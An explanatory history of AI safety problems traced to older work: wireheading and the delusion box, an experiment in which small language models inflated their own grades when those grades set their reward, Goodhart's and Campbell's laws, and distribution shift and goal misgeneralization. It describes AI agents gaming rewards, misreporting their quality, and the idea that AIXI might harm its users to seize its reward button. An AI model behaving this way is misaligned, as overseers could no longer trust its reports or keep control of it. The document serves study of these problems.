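The 2011 paper, taken alone, supports the view that theorists recognized wireheading without framing it as a safety problem. Its six references are all works of theory, including Hutter's book and the companion paper by Orseau and Ring. The paper calls using the box undesirable because the agent stops doing its job. It doesn't discuss harm to people, even when it suggests that an agent could find a safe place to use the box "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment." Yampolskiy, reviewing the same subject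 for a safety audience, lists the possibility that a machine would kill people to protect its reward channel.

Ring and Orseau do connect the problem to powerful AI. They presented the paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best kind to build, and warn that making other agents' objectives work as intended in the real world may take a great deal of effort. But they don't consider what an agent curious about every part of its environment might do to the people in it.

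Researchers had also framed the idea as a safety problem before 2011. In a book that Ring and Orseau cite, Hutter remarked on the danger that agents could threaten their teachers as they become more intelligent. In 2001, Yudkowsky made wireheading part of an argument about the future of humanity.

In 2001, Yudkowsky was more optimistic than the later discussion might suggest. He thought it was a fallacy that every intelligent system must come to value its indicator of success above success itself. If that were so, he argued, the system should go on to value the indicator of the indicator, and so on with no obvious stopping point. He also argued that an AI would judge possible futures by its present goals, so an AI with goals about the world would see a future in which it merely registered enormous success as a malfunction to avoid.

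This is consistent with the delusion box, because Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent fails when its goal refers only to its observations, while Yudkowsky was describing goals that refer to things outside the agent. Hibbard similarly proposes defining an agent's utility over its model of the world instead of its inputs. As an example, he says he doesn't take methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. His proposal requires the agent to have an accurate model, but he argues that an agent without one would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

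Yampolskiy was not persuaded by such solutions. He concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving machines, although many people believed that these machines would choose not to wirehead.

Yudkowsky brought the problem into AI safety from Lenat's work on Eurisko rather than discovering it independently. He opens his second discussion of wireheading with Lenat's account of the self-crediting rule, and calls a self-modifying system that ruins or exploits its own goals "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". He also suggests that the episode marked the beginning of the field. He added the safety framing and a more general account of the problem, and explained why Lenat's repair would not be enough. Sealing off the goal system had worked for Eurisko, and Yudkowsky thought it would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not in the long term.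 He proposed that an AI should treat any change to its goal system as suspect until it could predict the consequences well.

It is harder to tell whether Ring and Orseau reached the problem independently of the safety writers, because the two groups were in contact. Around 2004, participants in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, a thread on a mailing list about general AI, discussed Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. One participant complained that someone could carelessly give a self-improving machine the wrong utility function, and that Schmidhuber had inherited this problem from AIXI and did not seem to address it. Yudkowsky replied that this summed up the whole problem of Friendly AI, and that researchers generally overlooked it. Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that a Gödel machine would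 not keep an agent from using the delusion box.

Ring worked at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber was a director and where Hutter had developed AIXI. Yudkowsky had argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. His colleague Carl Shulman later recalled overhearing him discuss this with Schmidhuber, who first objected and then agreed. The idea could have passed from the safety writers to Ring and Orseau through Schmidhuber, but Shulman's recollection is weak evidence, and nothing shows that either of them learned it this way. A simpler explanation is that they got the idea from Hutter's book, which they certainly used.

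Accounts of Hutter's own view also conflict. In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had realized, after talking with people from the Singularity Institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. When a forum member who knew Hutter asked him about this, Hutter replied that he had never said it and that these were mainly open questions. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have misremembered, but thought it more likely that Hutter had been convinced and later changed his mind. He recalled Hutter proposing a variant of AIXI that gave so little weight to the future that it would stay in its box and press its button.

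The dispute has little effect on the history of the problem. Whatever Hutter said in conversation, he had written by 2005 that AIXI might take over its reward. The disagreement is over how likely he thought this was.

### From theory to self-grading language models

Hutter later took the problem more seriously than he had in 2005. In 2016 he and Tom Everitt published *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, which starts from the premise that highly intelligent reward-seeking agents have an incentive to short-circuit their reward sensors. They proposed that an agent should treat reward as evidence about what it ought to value, not as the thing it values. A constraint on the agent's actions then removes the incentive to tamper, in roughly the way that a person who wants to know the temperature gains nothing by holding a match to the thermometer.

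Experimental evidence took longer to appear. Yampolskiy's survey contained only two historical examples of wireheading by machines, both from Eurisko. Language models have since made the question more practical because developers increasingly have them criticize or score their own work during training.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when the grade a model gives itself determines its reward. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used 100 examples. A standard algorithm made the model's outputs more likely when they earned more reward than usual.

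The experiment had three conditions. In the first, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them had to come from using the grade as the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries on the summarization task, its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of the summaries was about 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward, both reward and quality were around 0.20.

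Africa and Ting also calculated grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average measured quality. On summarization, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward added roughly 0.37. On the film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 even with the link. Africa and Ting suspect that models inflate more on ambiguous tasks because honest work seems less likely to be rewarded there.

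Wireheading did not always stop a model from doing its task. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. In this respect it was unlike Olds and Milner's rats and closer to Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which can keep functioning in the world while it controls its reward.

The experiment's mathematics is similar to the delusion-box argument but simpler. Africa and Ting assume that a dishonest action guaranteeing the maximum reward of 1 is always available and that honest actions earn at most some lower amount, so the dishonest action earns more by at least the difference. This resembles Ring and Orseau's case with P equal to 1, where the agent is certain that the box exists and prefers it to any honest reward below the maximum.

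That certainty is also the experiment's main weakness as evidence. Lenat unintentionally gave Eurisko's rules access to their own ratings, but Africa and Ting deliberately gave their models control of the reward. The models did not have to discover the channel or overcome a safeguard, and training would favor high grades even in a model with no understanding of what the grades were for. The result shows that the incentive works on real language models, but not that a model would search for a reward channel its developers had tried to protect. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones.

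The experiment isn't an independent discovery either, since Africa and Ting cite Olds and Milner, Yudkowsky, Ring and Orseau, and Everitt and Hutter. They argue that wireheading differs from other reward hacking in its remedy, because most reward hacking calls for a better description of the task, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. Lenat had reached much the same conclusion when he moved part of Eurisko's code out of the program's reach. Africa and Ting doubt that this separation will be enough for more capable models. They think such models might inflate their grades even without a reward for it if they understood that people use those grades to decide whether to deploy them.

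## Measures that fail once they become targets

Africa and Ting's models inflated their own grades once the grades set their reward. People behave similarly when a number decides their pay or budget, and social scientists had described this decades before anyone trained a language model. Such a number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants. Researchers in management, psychology and economics each worked out how proxies fail once they become targets, mostly between 1956 and 1976.

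### Performance measures and rewards

V. F. Ridgway's article *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956) is about the numbers managers use to judge their staff. A summary by Martin, an accounting professor, lists several of Ridgway's cases. A public employment office rated its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they rushed the interviews and found jobs for very few applicants. Investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and toward the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases and put off more urgent ones.

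Ridgway saw problems with adding more measures too. An employee with several measures has to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. A composite score, which weights the measures and adds them up, fixes that trade-off in advance, but when the US Air Force tried one, it led to tension, low morale and antagonism between crews. Ridgway also warned that employees are likely to interpret even a measure meant purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job.

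Soviet investigators noticed the problem before Ridgway, concluding by 1940 that no single measure of a firm's success was adequate. Later reviews also pair Ridgway's article with a 1940 work by Merton, who went on to study discoveries made independently by more than one person.

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one of his examples, a university hopes its professors will not neglect their teaching but rewards them almost entirely for research. Kerr blamed the reward system, because the professors were responding to it sensibly.

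### Campbell's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell studied how to tell whether social programs work. In a 1976 paper, published in a journal in 1979, he proposed what he called two pessimistic laws. The first is that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The second is that greater use also makes the statistic more likely to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Later writers treat the two as one and call it Campbell's law.

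One of Campbell's cases was a school program in Texarkana, where private contractors taught undereducated children and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to particular questions on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, which was literally true, just as GenProg's empty list was literally in order. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators of achievement as long as teachers aimed at general competence.

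Police departments had a similar problem with their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve. They could raise it by not recording some complaints. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. The researcher Jerome Skolnick, whose work Campbell cited, believed that in many cases these confessions were false.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but he called the corruption of indicators one of the major problems to solve in evaluating social programs. He wanted researchers to study how people had uncovered it in the past, and why some statistics, such as the cost-of-living index, seemed fairly immune. This is a clear problem statement, and it comes close to a safety framing because Campbell expected the problem to get worse as quantitative evaluation spread. He was worried about the evaluation itself,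 however, and did not discuss AI.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, encountered the problem in a formula for the demand for money, which is the amount people want to hold given their incomes and the interest rate. If this relationship is stable, a central bank can control the growth of money by changing interest rates. In 1970 Goodhart helped estimate it for the UK and found it quite stable. The Bank used his work as one argument for removing its direct limits on bank lending, and the new system began in 1971.

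Lending and broad money, which includes deposits that earn interest, then grew much faster than the formula predicted. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that his equation broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart thinks much of the breakdown came from the change of system, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits. Banks raised their deposit rates so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The formula for a narrower definition of money, which the Bank did not use as its main indicator, continued to work.

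Similar formulas were failing in other countries, and the formula for the central bank's preferred definition of money almost always failed worst. Goodhart made a joke of this at a conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

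Goodhart's law began as a joke about a relationship between two quantities. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (FORRT glossary, *Goodhart's Law*).

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), supplied the kind of analysis that Goodhart's remark lacked. Economists at the time described the economy with models of this form:

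next state = F(current state, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. Economists compared two policies by running the model with each one and keeping θ the same. Lucas objected that θ reflects decisions people made under past policies, based on what they expected at the time. A new policy changes what people expect, which changes their decisions and therefore θ.

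Household spending was his easiest example. In Milton Friedman's theory, households spend a fixed share *k* of their permanent income, the income they expect to last. Their actual income also has temporary ups and downs. An economist who compares past spending with past income will therefore find that the amount spent out of each extra dollar is about

k × (variance of permanent income) ÷ (variance of permanent income + variance of temporary income)

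Suppose *k* is 0.9 and the two variances are equal. The economist will find that households spend 45 cents of each extra dollar. If the government then cuts taxes and everybody knows the cut is permanent, households will spend 90 cents of each extra dollar. If it sends them a single rebate instead, they will spend very little of it. The estimate of 45 cents was correct for the past but is wrong for both policies, although nobody has cheated or tried to hit a target.

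Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasts, but argued that economists could not infer from this whether the models could compare policies. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, considers Lucas less pessimistic than Goodhart, because Lucas left economists the option of building their models on relationships that already allow for how rational people will react to a policy.

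### Counting the discoverers

Campbell and Goodhart have rival claims to priority. Jeffrey Rodamar examined these in 2018, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) cites him for the view that the two noted the problem independently and that Campbell was first. Goodhart spoke in 1975 and Campbell's paper is dated 1976, but Campbell had probably written much of it before it came out. It cites his own 1971 work for part of the argument, and its reference list describes another of his articles as due "probably 1975". Neither man was first if Ridgway's article counts as the same discovery.

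For this report, the number of independent discoveries matters more than who was first. Campbell cited Ridgway and used some of the same material, including the employment interviewers and the Soviet factories, so those two belong to one tradition. Kerr wrote in Ridgway's field, so it is hard to count his work as a separate discovery. Goodhart came to the problem through central banking, and there is no sign that he had read Campbell.

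Goodhart and Lucas were both macroeconomists, which makes a connection between them more likely. But Goodhart recalls basing his remark on the failed formulas, not on theory, which suggests he did not take it from Lucas. Lucas said that little in his essay was new, and that Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight had at least implied most of it.

The cluster therefore contains at least two independent recognitions and perhaps three. That fits Merton's conditions for a multiple discovery. By the 1970s governments were using statistics to set budgets, judge programs and control the money supply, so many people could see the statistics fail.

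They may not all have seen the same problem. Ridgway's interviewers neglected the part of their job that nobody counted, and Campbell's contractors corrupted the test, but Lucas's households only changed their expectations. Goodhart thought his law contained the core of the Lucas critique but was somewhat more general. Authorities that set a target want to show they met it, so they may change their own behavior or ignore manipulation by others. Ogburn and Thomas might not have counted all of this as one discovery.

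The best-known statement of the problem was neither the earliest nor the most carefully argued. Goodhart believed that his law spread because it seemed simpler than the Lucas critique. If he was right, the value of a problem statement depends partly on its wording. The wording that became popular was Strathern's, written more than twenty years after Goodhart's.

### Selection on a noisy score

Some of this can be stated exactly. Suppose an employer chooses among applicants by a test score *M*, which is the sum of true ability *G* and a random error *E*:

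M = G + E

Suppose also that ability and error are independent, that both follow a bell curve, and that both average zero. The best estimate of an applicant's ability is then

expected G = M × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. If the two variances are equal, an applicant who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2, and the other 2 points are luck. If the error has three times the variance of ability, the expected ability is only 1. Lucas's formula for household spending contains the same fraction, because his households also have to judge how much of a change is real.

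The employer will be disappointed by the people with top scores, but should still hire them. An applicant who scores 6 has an expected ability of 3, which is better than 2. In this simple case the proxy overstates ability, but selecting harder on it never does harm.

Luck may account for part of what Goodhart noticed. In the reposted account, he says that each country chose the definition of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable so far. The definition with the best past record had probably been lucky, so it would have done worse afterward even if every bank had carried on as before. Luck can't be the whole explanation if borrowers were also depositing their loans.

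Campbell mentioned that one of the tricks people were rumored to use in remedial education was to give the extra teaching only to the children who scored lowest on a first test. Some of those children had scored low just because they had a bad day, so the group would improve on the second test whether or not the teaching worked. Statisticians call this effect regression toward the mean.

### Paying for one task out of two

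In the employer's case the error is random. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a worker whose choices determine where the error occurs. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) repeats their example of a teacher who can prepare pupils for standardized tests or teach them creative problem-solving. Only the test preparation is easy to measure.

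Let *t₁* be the hours spent on test preparation and *t₂* the hours spent on problem-solving. The school pays a fixed salary plus a bonus *b* for each hour's worth of higher scores. The teacher then chooses the hours that maximize

b × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where *C* is the personal cost of working that many hours in total. Most people would rather do some work than none, so suppose this cost is lowest at 10 hours.

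1. With no bonus, the teacher works 10 hours and doesn't mind how they are divided. If the school asks for 5 hours of each, it gets them.
2. With any bonus at all, moving an hour from problem-solving to test preparation costs the teacher nothing and earns *b*. The teacher moves every hour, so *t₂* falls to zero.
3. Suppose the value of the teaching is *t₁* × *t₂*, so that each kind is worthless without the other. Without a bonus the value is 5 × 5 = 25. If a bonus persuades the teacher to work 14 hours, the value is 14 × 0 = 0.

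If a school pays a teacher a bonus for test scores, the teacher works harder and scores go up, but the pupils learn nothing of value. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the school can measure test results perfectly well.

This case is extreme because it assumes that the two kinds of work are equally tiring and that each is useless without the other. Relaxing either assumption may make a bonus worth paying, but the bonus should often be smaller than if test preparation were the teacher's only job. A manager could learn from Ridgway that paying for one task can damage another. Holmström and Milgrom's model also shows what the right size of the bonus depends on.

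### How the ideas reached AI safety

AI safety researchers openly borrowed these ideas from economics. Amodei and colleagues cited Goodhart's law in 2016, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal. The paper builds on an earlier discussion by Scott Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute).

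- Regressional: choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors, as with the applicant who scores 4.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. Average speed was a fair measure of walking until Sims's creatures grew tall enough to gain speed by falling over.
- Causal: somebody acts on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. In Steele's example, sales of wedding rings predict births, so a government tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings. People marry and have children without them.
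- Adversarial: somebody with different goals takes advantage of the proxy, as the contractors in Texarkana did. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the variant closest to Campbell's law.

The older writers had mostly described people who respond to a rule. Regressional and extremal failures can occur without such people, which makes Goodhart's law easier to apply to a fitness function. Manheim and Garrabrant also relate the law to AI safety, arguing that the damage depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and that AI makes the problem especially critical by increasing that power. But they give only a brief model of each variant and no evidence of how often each one occurs.

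Later work has asked how a proxy behaves as the pressure on it increases. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, start from the same sum of goal and error but allow the two to be related. They then look only at options that score above some threshold *m*, and raise the threshold. If goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the expected value of the goal is eventually about

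m × (Var(G) + Cov) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(E) + 2 × Cov)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when large errors tend to come with large true values. If the covariance is zero and the variances are nearly equal, this is about half of *m*, as in the employer's case. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this result benign. Among the very top scorers, the score says almost nothing about which option is better, but the goal still rises as the threshold does.

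The result is very different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much less rare than huge true values. An extremely high score is then almost certainly the result of an error. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors also tend to come with low true values, and the expected value of the goal shrinks in proportion to

1 ÷ m^(s − 1)

where *s* describes the shape of the tail, and a larger *s* means a lighter one. If *s* is 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, because harder selection leaves one with less and less of what one wanted.

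Campbell said that more use of an indicator brings more corruption, but he had no way to tell a proxy that merely exaggerates from one that becomes harmful. This mathematics provides one. It does not show which kind AI developers are using, because Majka and El-Mhamdi chose the relationship between goal and error in their example. They propose measuring the tails of real proxies next.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, drew on a different part of economics, the study of contracts. Economists and lawyers had long recognized that people can hardly ever write a complete contract, which would specify the reward for every action in every possible situation. The parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function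 is a contract with a machine and has gaps for similar reasons. Their argument answers the suspicion, which Amodei and colleagues had acknowledged, that reward hacking only reflects incompetent design, since even competent lawyers write incomplete contracts.

They also apply Holmström and Milgrom's result to machines. Fetching coffee is really two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, though a designer may think of it as one. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but will struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers. The designer might therefore do better to reward speed less than the available measurements would allow.

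Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the limits of the analogy. An employee has their own interests, so the contract has to give them a reason to serve the employer. A machine has only the goals its designers give it, but the two researchers argue that a conflict still arises as soon as the reward the designers wrote differs from what they meant.

Courts and customs also add implied terms to human contracts, which economists could usually take for granted. Someone paid for each box they carry across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because they know that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing their job or feeling guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI researchers would have to build machines that can work out the implied terms. Language models have since learned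 a great deal about such customs from human writing, but this has not stopped them from exploiting scores in ways people didn't intend.

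## Distribution shift in statistics

In Lucas's example, the old estimate stopped working because households changed their spending in response to a new government policy. A model can also fail without a new policy or target, when people use it on data unlike the data it was built from. This problem, called distribution shift, is the last of the five on the 2016 list. Operations researchers, statisticians and economists had worked on versions of it since the 1950s, for reasons unrelated to AI.

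### A model in a new population

Imagine a program that diagnoses an illness from scans. Adults make up 90% of the patients in its training data and children 10%. It gets 5% of the adults wrong and 40% of the children, so its average error is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

A clinic where half the patients are children then buys the program, and the average error becomes

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

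Only the mix of patients has changed, not the program or the illness. A developer who looked only at the average would have had little warning. Halving the error for adults would even have improved that average slightly more (2.25 points) than halving it for children (2 points).

Other things can change besides the mix. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the thing being predicted stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. In concept shift, the right answers change but the inputs look the same, which makes the shift harder to notice. For example, a recession can make the usual kind of loan applicant more likely to default.

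### Ordering stock for the worst demand

One early line of work began with the problem of a newsvendor who has to order papers before knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are worthless. The standard solution requires the full probability distribution of demand. In *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), Herbert Scarf assumed that the vendor knows only the average and variance of demand. He looked for the order that maximizes the worst-case expected profit across all distributions with that average and variance.

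Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, restate his answer. Unless the profit margin is so thin that it is best to order nothing, the vendor should order

μ + (σ ÷ 2) × (2η − 1) ÷ √(η × (1 − η))

Here μ is the average demand, σ is its standard deviation (the square root of the variance), and η is the profit on each sale as a share of the price. Scarf tried an average of 50 and a variance of 50. If a paper costs 10 cents and sells for a dollar, η is 0.9 and the vendor should order about 59. The worst distribution for that order has 48 customers on nine days out of ten and 71 on the tenth. A vendor who assumed a bell curve would also order 59. But if the paper costs one cent, η is 0.99, and Scarf's rule gives 85 while the bell curve gives 66. Scarf himself noticed that the two rules nearly agree when η is between 0.05 and 0.95,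 and that his gives a larger order when η is higher.

Critics object that real demand never takes just two values, so the vendor is preparing for an absurd case. Das and colleagues reply that the size of the order is what matters in practice, and they show that Scarf's order is also the best one for a particular heavy-tailed demand distribution. In their simulations with high profit margins, mixing even a little heavy-tailed demand into an ordinary distribution was enough for the cautious order to do better.

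Scarf's method is an early case of distributionally robust optimization. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give its general form, which in slightly different notation is

minimize over θ: the maximum, over all P in 𝒫, of E_P[loss(θ, Z)]

θ is the decision, and Z is whatever the decision-maker can't know in advance. P is one possible probability distribution of Z, 𝒫 is the set of distributions the decision-maker wants to guard against, and E_P is the average if P is the true distribution. For the newsvendor, θ is the size of the order, Z is demand, and 𝒫 contains every distribution of demand with the given average and variance.

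In the medical example, θ is the choice of program and 𝒫 is a range of possible patient mixes. Suppose a second program is wrong for 12% of adults and 15% of children.

| Share of children | Error of first program | Error of second program |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 13.5% |
| 100% | 40% | 15% |

A developer who minimizes the average error on the training data picks the first program. One who wants to be safe under any mix picks the second, which makes more errors if the mix never changes. The first program is better as long as fewer than about 22% of the patients are children, so the choice of program depends on which mixes the developer includes in 𝒫. Someone has to choose those mixes, because the formula does not determine them.

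Kuhn and colleagues also report that control engineers, who design systems that must stay stable when conditions vary, independently developed similar worst-case ideas. They list four names that different communities have given to what goes wrong when people optimize against an estimated distribution as if it were the true one: the optimizer's curse, error maximization, optimization bias and overfitting. The different names suggest that people kept running into the problem without a common literature, though they do not prove four independent discoveries.

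### Bad measurements and missing people

Statisticians came to a related problem through faulty data. Suppose nine instruments read 10 and a tenth, which is broken, reads 110. The mean is 20, which is nowhere near any of the readings, while the median is still 10. The median has its own cost, because it wastes information when all the instruments work. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), Peter Huber modeled data as a mixture:

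observed distribution = (1 − ε) × assumed distribution + ε × any other distribution

where ε is the share of bad data. He then found estimators, somewhere between the mean and the median, that do best when the contamination is as bad as possible. Hampel (1992), in his *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be only approximately right.

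Huber had predecessors. George Box studied departures from the bell curve in 1953. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) recalls that Tukey produced hundreds of original ideas and presented some of them only in lectures or draft memoranda. As with the anecdotes in evolutionary computation, it seems safer to count robust statistics as one community.

It is less clear that Huber and Scarf had the same problem. Both plan for a distribution they don't know, but Huber wants to protect an estimate from a small, strange part of the data. In the medical example, the children are that part, and a method that treated them as contamination would give them less weight, which would leave the clinic worse off. Kuhn and colleagues make the related mathematical point that many estimators in robust statistics follow from the formula above if one plans for the best distribution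 in the set instead of the worst.

Economists had trouble estimating wages because their data left out people who didn't work. Suppose 100 women have the same schooling, and employers would pay half of them $10 an hour and the other half $20. If 10 of the first group and 40 of the second take jobs, their average wage is $18, although the average offer to all 100 was $15. A researcher who sees only the wages of working women will overestimate what the others could earn.

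Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treated this as a case of a missing variable. For people who end up in the sample,

average outcome = the usual prediction from *x* + the average error among people like them who were selected

An ordinary regression leaves out the last term. Heckman's method estimates that term from the factors that determine who enters the sample, then adds it to the regression as another variable. Heckman used it to re-estimate a model of women's labor supply. The correction depends on assumptions about the errors, originally that they are normally distributed. Later economists put considerable effort into relaxing these assumptions.

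### Reweighting the data

If the relationship between *x* and *y* stays the same and only the inputs change, there is a simpler remedy. The developer can count each training example more heavily if examples like it will be more common in use:

minimize over θ: (1 ÷ n) × the sum over all i of [p\*(xᵢ) ÷ p₀(xᵢ)] × loss(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, n is the number of training examples, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and correct answer of example i. The density p₀(x) measures how common an input is in the training data, and p\*(x) how common it will be in use. For the clinic, each adult gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and each child a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. The first program's weighted error on its old data is then 22.5%, so the clinic could have predicted the failure before diagnosing any patients.

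Weighting becomes unreliable when the two populations differ greatly. If only one training patient in a thousand were a child, each child would count 500 times, and a few odd scans could determine the result. If the training data included no children, weighting could not correct for their absence.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira published this method in 2000 and coined "covariate shift" for the title of his paper. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), he writes that statisticians had long known that how a population is sampled changes the distribution, and that the weighting was not his main contribution. He had moved on to studying evolutionary trees, partly because he lacked a good application for covariate shift.

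The 2009 book grew out of a workshop at a 2006 machine learning conference. The editors thought the field had paid the subject relatively little attention until recently, since textbook methods assume that training and test data have the same distribution. Their opening example is a spam filter that took years to build, by which time spam had changed. The book draws on older work. In his chapter, Amos Storkey credits Heckman with the first solution to selection bias and notes that the problem reduces to covariate shift if selection depends only on the inputs. In another chapter, the philosopher David Corfield finds the same question in philosophy, where people had long asked which past regularities one may project onto new cases.

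The contributors disagree about how much reweighting helps. Storkey argues that it should make no difference when the model is correct. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but it doesn't change the cancer risk of someone with given smoking habits, so a correct model of that risk needs no adjustment. On this view, reweighting mostly lets people keep using a model that is too simple, by fitting it well only where they will apply it. Masashi Sugiyama answers that very flexible models are unreliable on limited data, so people have to choose among imperfect models and need the weights to compare them fairly.

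Shai Ben-David's more fundamental objection is that the covariate shift assumption is almost uninformative without a restriction on the rule that assigns labels. Suppose every training example has the label 1 and every example in use has the label 0. If no input appears in both sets, this is consistent with covariate shift, because a single unchanging rule could have produced all the labels. Storkey adds that only "the most foolhardy practitioner" would rely on such a correction without checking any results in the new setting.

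### What AI safety borrowed

Amodei and colleagues borrowed much of this work in 2016, a clear case of transfer rather than independent recognition. They give the weighting formula with the same ratio of densities, citing Shimodaira and the 2009 book. They also recommend methods from econometrics that make only partial assumptions about the data, and say that economists had done most of the work on them. They don't cite Scarf, Huber or Heckman, but for cautious behavior under uncertainty they cite a paper on robust decision-making by Wiesemann, Kuhn and a third author. Wiesemann and Kuhn later co-wrote the survey that traces the field back to Scarf.

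"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) changed the emphasis by asking that a system not only perform well on new data but also detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Dario Amodei and his coauthors worried about an autonomous agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage. Some of them had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. The paper also objects to the covariate shift assumption on safety grounds, because nobody can test it without correct answers from the new setting, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

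The earlier work mostly lacked this safety framing. The risks were that Scarf's vendor would lose money, Heckman's economist would publish a wrong estimate, and the spam filter's makers would annoy their customers. Even after 2016, the two literatures stayed fairly separate. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* describes previous discussions of the link as often limited to narrow cases or informal analogies, and argues that some types of shift and some safety problems can be formally reduced to each other.

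### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Safety researchers later added a distinction that the older formulas leave out. A system can fail in a new setting because it loses its skills or because it uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded, and both failures can produce the same error rate. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the second kind of failure goal misgeneralization.

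Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. Going right had earned exactly the same reward in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

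Unlike in reward hacking, the reward here was correct, and the agent got a low score by the very measure that had trained it.

Other experiments showed how hard it is to tell what an agent has learned. The training method uses two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how good each situation is. The second network gave its highest estimates to positions next to the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so the two networks had learned different wrong goals. In a maze game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though it is hard to say which choice was wrong.

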